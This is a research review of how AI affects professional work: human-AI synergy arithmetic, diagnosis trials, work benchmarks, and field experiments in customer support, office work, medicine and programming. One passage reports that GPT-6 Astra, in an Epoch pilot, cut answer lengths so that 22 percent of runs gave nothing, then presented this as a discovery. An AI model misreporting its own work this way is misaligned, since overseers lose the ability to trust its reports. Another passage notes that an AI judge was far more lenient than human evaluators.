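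Clicks are a better measure of an advertisement than a grader's opinion, because customers don't know they are taking part. But the result depends on the quality of the draft, since anchoring to a draft is harmful only if the expert could have written a better one, which was more often the case with the models of that time.

In the controlled experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in 2025, productivity gains ranged from about 20 to 60 percent. Over 70 percent of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, and most tested GPT-based models. The range therefore reflects how much early chatbots helped people with the kind of work that suited the chatbots best.

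### When a pair can beat both of its members

Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either could alone. This is possible when the two make different mistakes and the person can tell whose answer to trust.

Suppose an AI gets 85 out of 100 cases right, and a professional working alone gets 70. The professional is then shown the AI's answers and can overrule them. If she corrects 6 of its 15 errors but changes 12 of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 79 cases right, which is 9 more than she got alone but 6 fewer than the AI got alone.

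More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its errors that the professional fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair's accuracy is *a*(1−*s*) + (1−*a*)*f*, which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1−*a*)*f* is greater than *as*. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. A professional who fixes half of the errors has the following margin:

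| AI's accuracy alone | Share of right answers she can spoil before the pair does worse than the AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

A professional who wrongly changes one in ten of the AI's right answers improves the results in the second row and worsens them in the third, even though her judgement is the same in both.

The experimental evidence fits this pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights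 how much the second result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older systems that classify or predict, so its results might not hold for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

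Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9 percent, also included the AI alone. The finding about synergy is based on this group, which may differ from the rest. The other comparisons cannot show whether the person contributed anything. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the papers tested models that were already old. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and acknowledge that the agents may have misread others.

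The standard is also demanding, because the analysis compares the pair with whichever of the person or the AI did better, and an employer does not always know in advance which that will be. If scores depend partly on luck, picking the higher of the two favours the luckier one. This probably makes the pairs look somewhat worse than they are, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

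Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Judging by the arithmetic above, dividing the work might help because a person who does a separate part of the task has no opportunity to spoil the AI's right answers.

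*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) analysed all three arms and found synergy on two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts, where pairs beat the better of person and AI by 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, the estimated advantage was 4.2 points, but the data were also consistent with a small loss. The LSAT part had only 20 questions, and the AI got 7 wrong, which left people few errors to correct. The study is evidence that synergy can happen, but weaker evidence that lawyers or doctors should expect it, because none of the three tasks is professional work.

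### Doctors, AI and both

Medicine has some of the best three-way comparisons, because diagnoses have right answers and doctors have long used practice cases to test each other. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

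The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than their own and mostly did not benefit. One of the researchers, Jonathan Chen, told the *New York Times* that many had treated the chatbot like a search engine and asked it narrow questions, and that only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case. The researchers had written careful prompts for the AI-alone arm, so part of the gap may reflect skill with the tool, which doctors could learn. A second trial by the same group gives some support for this view. Ninety-two physicians read cases and decided how to treat the patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The AI had augmented these physicians, but there was still no clear sign that they had improved on its answers.

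*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The radiologists discounted the predictions even when the AI was right. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

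Newer systems have widened the gap between doctors and AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in April by researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real cases from the hospital's emergency department, at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed both the doctors and GPT-4. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from epocrates, identifies it as o1. OpenAI had introduced o1 in 2024, so the result was already out of date when it was published.

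In most of these tests, the doctor or the AI receives the facts of the case and only has to interpret them, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has to gather them. Its developers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters that each begin with a short description of the patient. A separate "gatekeeper" model reveals a symptom or test result only if the doctor or the AI asks for it. Each visit and test has a price, so ordering everything counts as poor practice. MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians, who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test.

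In the version of the study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the very hard cases, and generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right in 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent, a smaller but still very large gap. The second comparison is more informative about ordinary medicine, because the very hard cases came from a journal that picks them for their difficulty, and a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist.

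These figures compare the AI with physicians working without it. If the earlier arithmetic applies, a physician who can overrule a system that is 80 percent accurate, and who corrects half of its errors, improves on it only if they spoil fewer than one in eight of its right answers. Physicians who are right in 47 percent of cases on their own may find this hard. They might still help in ways the score does not measure, such as noticing that a patient is too frail for the test the system has ordered.

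### AI alone on professional deliverables

A diagnosis is a single answer, but most professionals deliver something larger, such as a report, a set of accounts or a design. Several tests now compare an AI's version of such work with a professional's. None of these tests includes a group of people using AI, so they show only whether AI could do the task.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. The finished work is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that an expert from the field compares unlabeled versions by the AI and a professional, then picks the better one or calls a tie.

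When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied slightly less than half the time. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent in March 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, in which a language model compares the results of different AI systems. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo scores, which rank the models against each other but do not show how often any of them would beat a professional. A difference of 10 points means that the higher-scoring model should win about 51 percent of the time.

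Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, including animations, architectural plans, 3D models, music and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

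GPT-5.2 passed only 2.5 percent of these projects, although it had matched or beaten professionals on 71 percent of GDPval tasks. The type of work seems to explain much of the difference. GDPval consists largely of office documents, which language models can write directly, while many freelance projects require the AI to operate professional software and judge the result by eye or ear. Scale Labs analyzed the early failures and found amateurish quality in 46 percent and incomplete work in 36 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Every model failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while AI took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

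Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent of the projects. Its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 41.3 percent in November, compared with about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this one of the new model's most important gains and takes it as proof that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

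An automation rate of 41 percent reduces human work by less than 41 percent, because someone still has to brief the AI and check its output. If this takes two hours per project, and a freelancer has to redo every failed project from scratch, the expected human time for an 11.5-hour project is 2 + (1−*p*) × 11.5 hours, where *p* is the automation rate.

| Best model | Automation rate | Expected human hours per project |
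|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | 13.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 8.8 |

On these assumptions, trying the AI first wastes time until the automation rate passes 17 percent, so a sensible freelancer would have started doing it only in the second half of 2026. In practice, AI would become worthwhile sooner, because failed attempts can contain usable parts and a freelancer who knows which kinds of project AI does well would try it only on those.

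The calculation also depends on the person recognising bad work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed two to three times as many of the newest models' projects as people did. For now, checking such work takes some of the same skill as doing it, which is a reason to think that demand for experienced people to check work will outlast demand for their other tasks.

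Results in law and finance are closer to those of GDPval. APEX-Agents, a test from the recruitment company Mercor, sets AI agents multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the autumn 2026 scores on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5 percent, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5 percent.

These leaps in scores don't necessarily mean that the technology improves in leaps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. From over 60,000 evaluations, they found little evidence that AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks, and much more evidence of steady improvement across a broad range. Steady improvement can still produce a leap in scores because clients accept or reject whole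 projects. If many projects are just below the standard, a modest improvement can bring a large number of them up to it at once.

### What a set task leaves out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but argued that even high scores would not mean AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For each task, someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files.

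Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested AI on its own work, which has had less of this preparation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average, but a manager would have sent all of their work back for revision. In November, Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard.

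The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced none, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. It could not have made this mistake on a set task with a fixed procedure. Hong and colleagues had to drop basic chart drawing from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task. The researchers expect other tasks to follow as AI reaches the standard for each.

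Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who worked on the consultant and Procter & Gamble experiments, comes to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). After using Fable 5.2 before its launch, he judges that it often performs at the level of a human expert. He writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are presumably also harder for users to anticipate.

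Clients are missing from nearly all of these tests. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with them, such as tutoring and customer service. In Microsoft's encounters, the gatekeeper answers whatever question it receives, while a real patient may forget a symptom, hide it or mention it only after coming to trust the doctor. The AI in the Boston study worked from the hospital's records of past patients. Nurses and doctors had examined these patients and decided what to record, so even the "AI alone" arm depended on human work. AI might learn to do some of this work, but a test that starts from written records cannot measure whether it can.

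Participants in these experiments aren't liable for errors in their work. One who pastes in an AI's press release risks, at worst, a low grade and a smaller bonus. A press officer who did the same at work could lose a client or face a lawsuit over an invented quotation, and so would probably check the text more carefully. The extra checking would make the time saved smaller than the 40 percent that Noy and Zhang measured. The higher stakes might also make the person more useful, by giving them more reason to find the AI's errors.

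The design can also underestimate AI. Goh and colleagues' physicians had an hour with the tool, and most of Dell'Acqua's consultants had little or no training with theirs. Experiments that last an hour or a day are too short to show whether people who use AI every day would learn where it fails and redesign their work around it, or grow used to it and stop checking.

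## Experiments and rollouts inside workplaces

Studies inside companies follow people for weeks or years while they do their own jobs for real customers. The gains are usually smaller than on set tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them at 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally lower in studies where researchers observed a change they had not designed.

### Randomised experiments and staggered rollouts

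In a randomised field experiment, as in the experiments on set tasks, researchers choose at random which workers get the AI. Both groups also work through the same busy season, so any difference between them comes from the tool or from chance, and chance is an unlikely explanation when the sample is large.

This comparison measures the effect of having access to the tool, but people with access may not use it. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide the effect of access by how much access raised use. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 percent, though on an average day they used the assistant in only 28.7 percent of their chats. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that going from never using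 the assistant to always using it would cut the time by about 27.6 percent. The calculation assumes that access makes no difference to people who don't use the tool.

In a staggered rollout, a company gives workers an AI tool at different times, on a schedule it chooses. Researchers measure how much each worker's results change after the tool arrives, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between workers and the effects of anything that affects everybody at once, such as tax season. It can't separate the tool's effect from that of something else that changes for a worker at the same time. If managers choose people who are already improving, the estimate includes improvement that would have happened without the tool. The method also misses any benefit of AI that reaches the whole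 company in the same month.

The first large workplace study of generative AI shows how much such corrections matter. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents for a business software company, which introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47 percent more than agents who never got it, who resolved 1.7. But the agents who got the assistant were resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it, and agents also improve with experience. After allowing for both, the researchers estimated the assistant's effect at 15 percent. The estimate in the 2023 version of the paper was 14 percent.

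The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers. The results were similar, but the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the treated workers with all the other agents.

### Customer support: when AI supplies missing knowledge

Most of these agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses, in chats that averaged 40 minutes. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020. It suggested replies and relevant documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents.

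The assistant therefore helped most where agents did not yet work like the best ones. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour with it, and agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in issues resolved an hour, but the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

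Software outages let the researchers test whether agents had learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. These agents seem to have learned from what they copied, which somewhat eases the concern about "passive pasting". However, outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

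The assistant may also degrade the data it learns from. The developers trained later versions on the best agents' chats, but those agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. If the best agents stop working out their own answers, the AI will have fewer good examples of how to solve new problems. The researchers saw no decline in the assistant during the study.

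Alibaba's experiment tested a similar tool on shorter, simpler conversations about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. It ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 and included 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. About half received an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant could help an agent diagnose a problem and write a reply, but company rules still limited which remedies the agent could offer, so customers did not get better refunds.

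Agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while in the top fifth it lowered them by 0.28. Some of this convergence may be regression to the mean, because a group chosen for low ratings includes some agents who were just unlucky and whose ratings tend to recover with or without AI. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents in the control group should remove this effect, but the estimated gain nearly equals the whole rise in ratings among the treated agents, which would mean that the unlucky agents in the control group hardly recovered.

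The best agents also seem to have done worse on measures that the researchers did not use to sort them, and these results are less open to this doubt. For top agents, using the assistant lengthened response times by 9 percent and made customers more likely to come back within ten minutes. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the top fifth seem to have spent more time away from each customer while starting work on others, though that estimate is imprecise and their total time per chat did not change significantly. Agents across the whole experiment had been in the job for about four months on average, so even the "top" agents were beginners by the standards of most professions.

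### Telemarketing: when AI removes the routine part

Skilled workers gained most in an experiment that gave AI the first part of a task and people the rest. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, studied a telemarketing company where an AI system made the first contact with customers and identified potential buyers, whom human agents then tried to persuade. On average, agents with this help answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more, but the effect was much larger for the more skilled agents.

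The two kinds of help can have opposite effects on the gap between novices and experts. Suppose agents spend six hours a day finding interested customers and two hours persuading them. A novice makes one sale per hour of persuasion, and an expert makes three. One AI system coaches the novice to 2.5 sales an hour but teaches the expert nothing. Another finds the customers, so both agents can spend all eight hours persuading them.

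| Type of help | Novice's sales per day | Expert's sales per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| AI supplies missing knowledge | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| AI finds the customers | 8 | 24 | 16 |

The last row assumes that the AI can find four times as many interested customers. It also leaves out how people respond to a day of only difficult conversations. In interviews, the skilled telemarketers said they used the extra time with serious customers to develop new sales scripts and felt better about their work. The less skilled made few improvements to their scripts and felt worse. Removing easy cases could also deprive beginners of practice.

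Whether AI narrows or widens the gap therefore depends partly on how a company uses it. The same company can use AI both to automate work and to coach workers. At Alibaba, a chatbot speaks to customers first and passes those it can't help to human agents, so it was already handling some of the easy cases before the assistant began coaching agents on the rest.

### Office work: less email, the same meetings

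Customer service agents mostly work alone, but much office work depends on colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large companies access to Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot could summarise and draft emails, help write documents, and answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the experiment with the companies and employed most of the researchers.

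Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. They replied to about as many conversations as before. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

The 3.6 hours probably include time not spent reading or writing emails. The researchers measured email time in sessions, which ended once a worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so someone who checks email less often will have shorter sessions even if each message takes as long to read. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, estimated that users spent only half an hour less per week reading email. The larger figure may better measure how much email interrupts the day than how much work it involves.

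Time in meetings did not change, although workers used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, than in any other program. The companion report found as many companies with significant rises in meeting time as with significant falls. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can change how they handle their inboxes without asking anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Workers with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves. A more complicated possibility is that better meetings encouraged people to hold more of them, which cancelled out the time saved, but Dillon and colleagues found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended.

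The results for documents fit this explanation less well. Copilot users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25 percent faster, but were not significantly faster on documents they wrote alone. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using AI to keep track of colleagues' edits than to draft text. The number of documents each person completed hardly changed, so there was no sign that people had taken on new responsibilities.

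The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little reason to reorganise around it. Workers with access used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at the company with the lowest use, compared with 75 percent at the company with the highest. A person's employer predicted their use better than their work habits before the experiment did. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about what individuals do with an early tool when their organisation stays the same.

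### Medicine: minutes saved and burnout

AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the notes, need less coordination. The doctor still sees the patient and remains responsible for the record, but corrects a draft instead of writing from scratch.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or work as usual for two months. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. Notes had taken about four and a half minutes, so Nabla saved roughly 25 seconds per patient, or eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 people. Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, so the saving on notes the AI drafted was probably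 larger.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) found larger benefits among 66 clinicians in a trial led from the University of Wisconsin. All the clinicians eventually received the scribe, but in random order. With it, they spent about half an hour less per day on documentation, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

Burnout scores come from questionnaires, and clinicians knew whether they had the scribe, so their hopes for the tool may have improved their answers. A scribe could also relieve doctors in ways that time measurements don't capture, for example by letting them look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Saving a few minutes a day may not free enough time for another appointment, in which case the scribe makes the doctor's work easier without increasing the number of patients treated.

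### Programming: felt speed and measured speed

The most cited experiment on programmers found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Randomising tasks let them compare each developer's work with and without AI.

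Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers thought it had made them 20 percent faster. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, considers this 39-point gap the central result. The developers may have mistaken reduced effort for reduced time, since reading code as an AI writes it can be less tiring than writing it oneself. The gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how many hours AI saves them, including those that companies use to judge their tools.

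METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, and its estimates no longer showed a slowdown. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first experiment now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, although neither estimate excluded the possibility of no change. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low. Control groups become harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful, and some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without it. Others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI.

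### Twice as much code

Researchers can avoid this problem by following developers as they take up AI by choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests.

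The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so splitting the same work into smaller pieces does not explain the increase. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of it.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, AI was associated with a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once. It may have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers that everyone used, or from something else, so the effect of AI is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on a link between output and accumulated use, and productive developers accumulate more use anyway. Two stricter methods gave gains of around 15 percent,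 which were not clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The benefit also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. METR's developers had also worked on mature projects, which may partly explain why they gained so little in early 2025.

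Someone had to review all the new code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review, which covered 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent later. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Applying the reported shares to the growth in volume shows what happened for every 100 pull requests that the company used to receive:

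| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but nine times as many changes went through without a human reviewer. AI had automated most of the code writing and part of the review.

So far there is no sign that quality collapsed. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss flaws that take months to appear, or working code that nobody at the company understands.

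In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Automated review also created a new task, with 89 percent checking whether the AI's comments on pull requests were valid.

### From code to finished software

More pull requests are valuable only if they lead to software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with undetected AI users.

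The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task by themselves. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding independent agents brought it to 180 percent. But the increase shrank at each step towards a finished product:

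| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = before AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work of the previous stage with new human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one input can make up for less of the other. When the work reaching a stage grows by 1 percent, the stage's output rises by *θ* percent. If that work grows by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

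Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5 and reviewers are already fully occupied, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent.

The calculation holds human effort at each later stage fixed. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, by contrast, automation helps because workers move their freed time to the remaining tasks. Developers could likewise spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, and companies can use AI for review, as the company with the doubling target did. Demirer told MIT Sloan that organisations should look for where people spend too much time and see how AI could help there.

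Adoption was not random in this study, and people often try a new tool when they are about to be busy. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without generative AI, a paid GitHub subscription and the software-packaging tool Docker. Commits rose by 14 percent after people adopted the GitHub subscription and by 23 percent after they adopted Docker. Those products may themselves have raised output, but part of the 40 percent gain measured for autocomplete could also reflect busy periods. Busy periods are less likely to explain the much larger effect of agents, or why the gains shrink between code and releases.

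Releases may still overstate the benefit to users. The researchers counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a small tool for ten employees that can be worth building even though it would fail in an app store.

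These studies suggest different reasons why the gains from AI grow over time. At the company with the doubling target, output rose as developers gained experience with AI, and users' output did not clearly increase relative to non-users' when new models appeared. Among early adopters of Claude Code on GitHub, the gain stayed fairly flat for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users, whose underlying model stayed the same, had no such rise.

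The GitHub evidence is stronger on this point because the company had so few developers left without AI that a comparison could easily have missed the effect of a new model, and would have missed it entirely if the model helped everyone at once. If better models are the main cause, these studies are already out of date, because the GitHub data on adopters end in December 2025 and the company's data end in April 2026.

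### The workers these studies leave out

All of these studies measure people while they have the job, so they can show that AI augments those workers, but an employer could use the higher output to employ fewer of them. An agent who resolves 15 percent more issues an hour needs 13 percent fewer hours to resolve the same number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for labour. They note that companies might respond by hiring more novices, or by developing AI that replaces agents altogether.

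A company could make such a cut without dismissing anyone. About 60 percent of contact centre agents leave their jobs each year, according to industry estimates cited by the researchers. At that rate, a company that stopped replacing them would have 13 percent fewer agents in about three months. The people it did not hire would not appear in a study of its agents. Fewer agents also quit after the AI assistant arrived, which is good for them but means fewer vacancies for others.

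A randomised experiment has the same limitation. It compares workers who have AI with colleagues who don't. If the company freezes hiring because of AI, the freeze affects both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure it. Alibaba's experiment ended after four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to all its agents the next day, which left no control group for measuring later effects.

Figures from the company with the doubling target give a rare hint about demand. Its total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, while pull requests per active developer grew to 2.09 times, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them were probably managers who had returned to programming, and others may have been new staff. The company was evidently not using AI to produce the same software with fewer programmers, but its figures don't show how many it would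 have hired without AI.

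## Records of use: how much work people delegate and how much they share with AI

Workplace studies measure what people produce with AI, but most don't show much about how a person and an AI divide a task. AI companies can study this in their own logs. They sort samples of sessions into automated use, in which the user hands a task over, and augmented use, in which the user works on it with the AI. The samples run to millions of sessions and come from people using AI for their own purposes, not for an experiment.

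### How Anthropic labels a session

Anthropic has published a series of such studies, the Anthropic Economic Index, since February 2025. For the first, it took about a million conversations with Claude from seven days and kept only those about work, as an employee explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Claude answers set questions about each conversation, and the researchers see only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

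Each conversation is matched to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks by occupation. This identifies the task but not the user's job, so a patient who asks about drug interactions might add to the count for pharmacists. In a survey that Anthropic linked to its records in 2026, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions.

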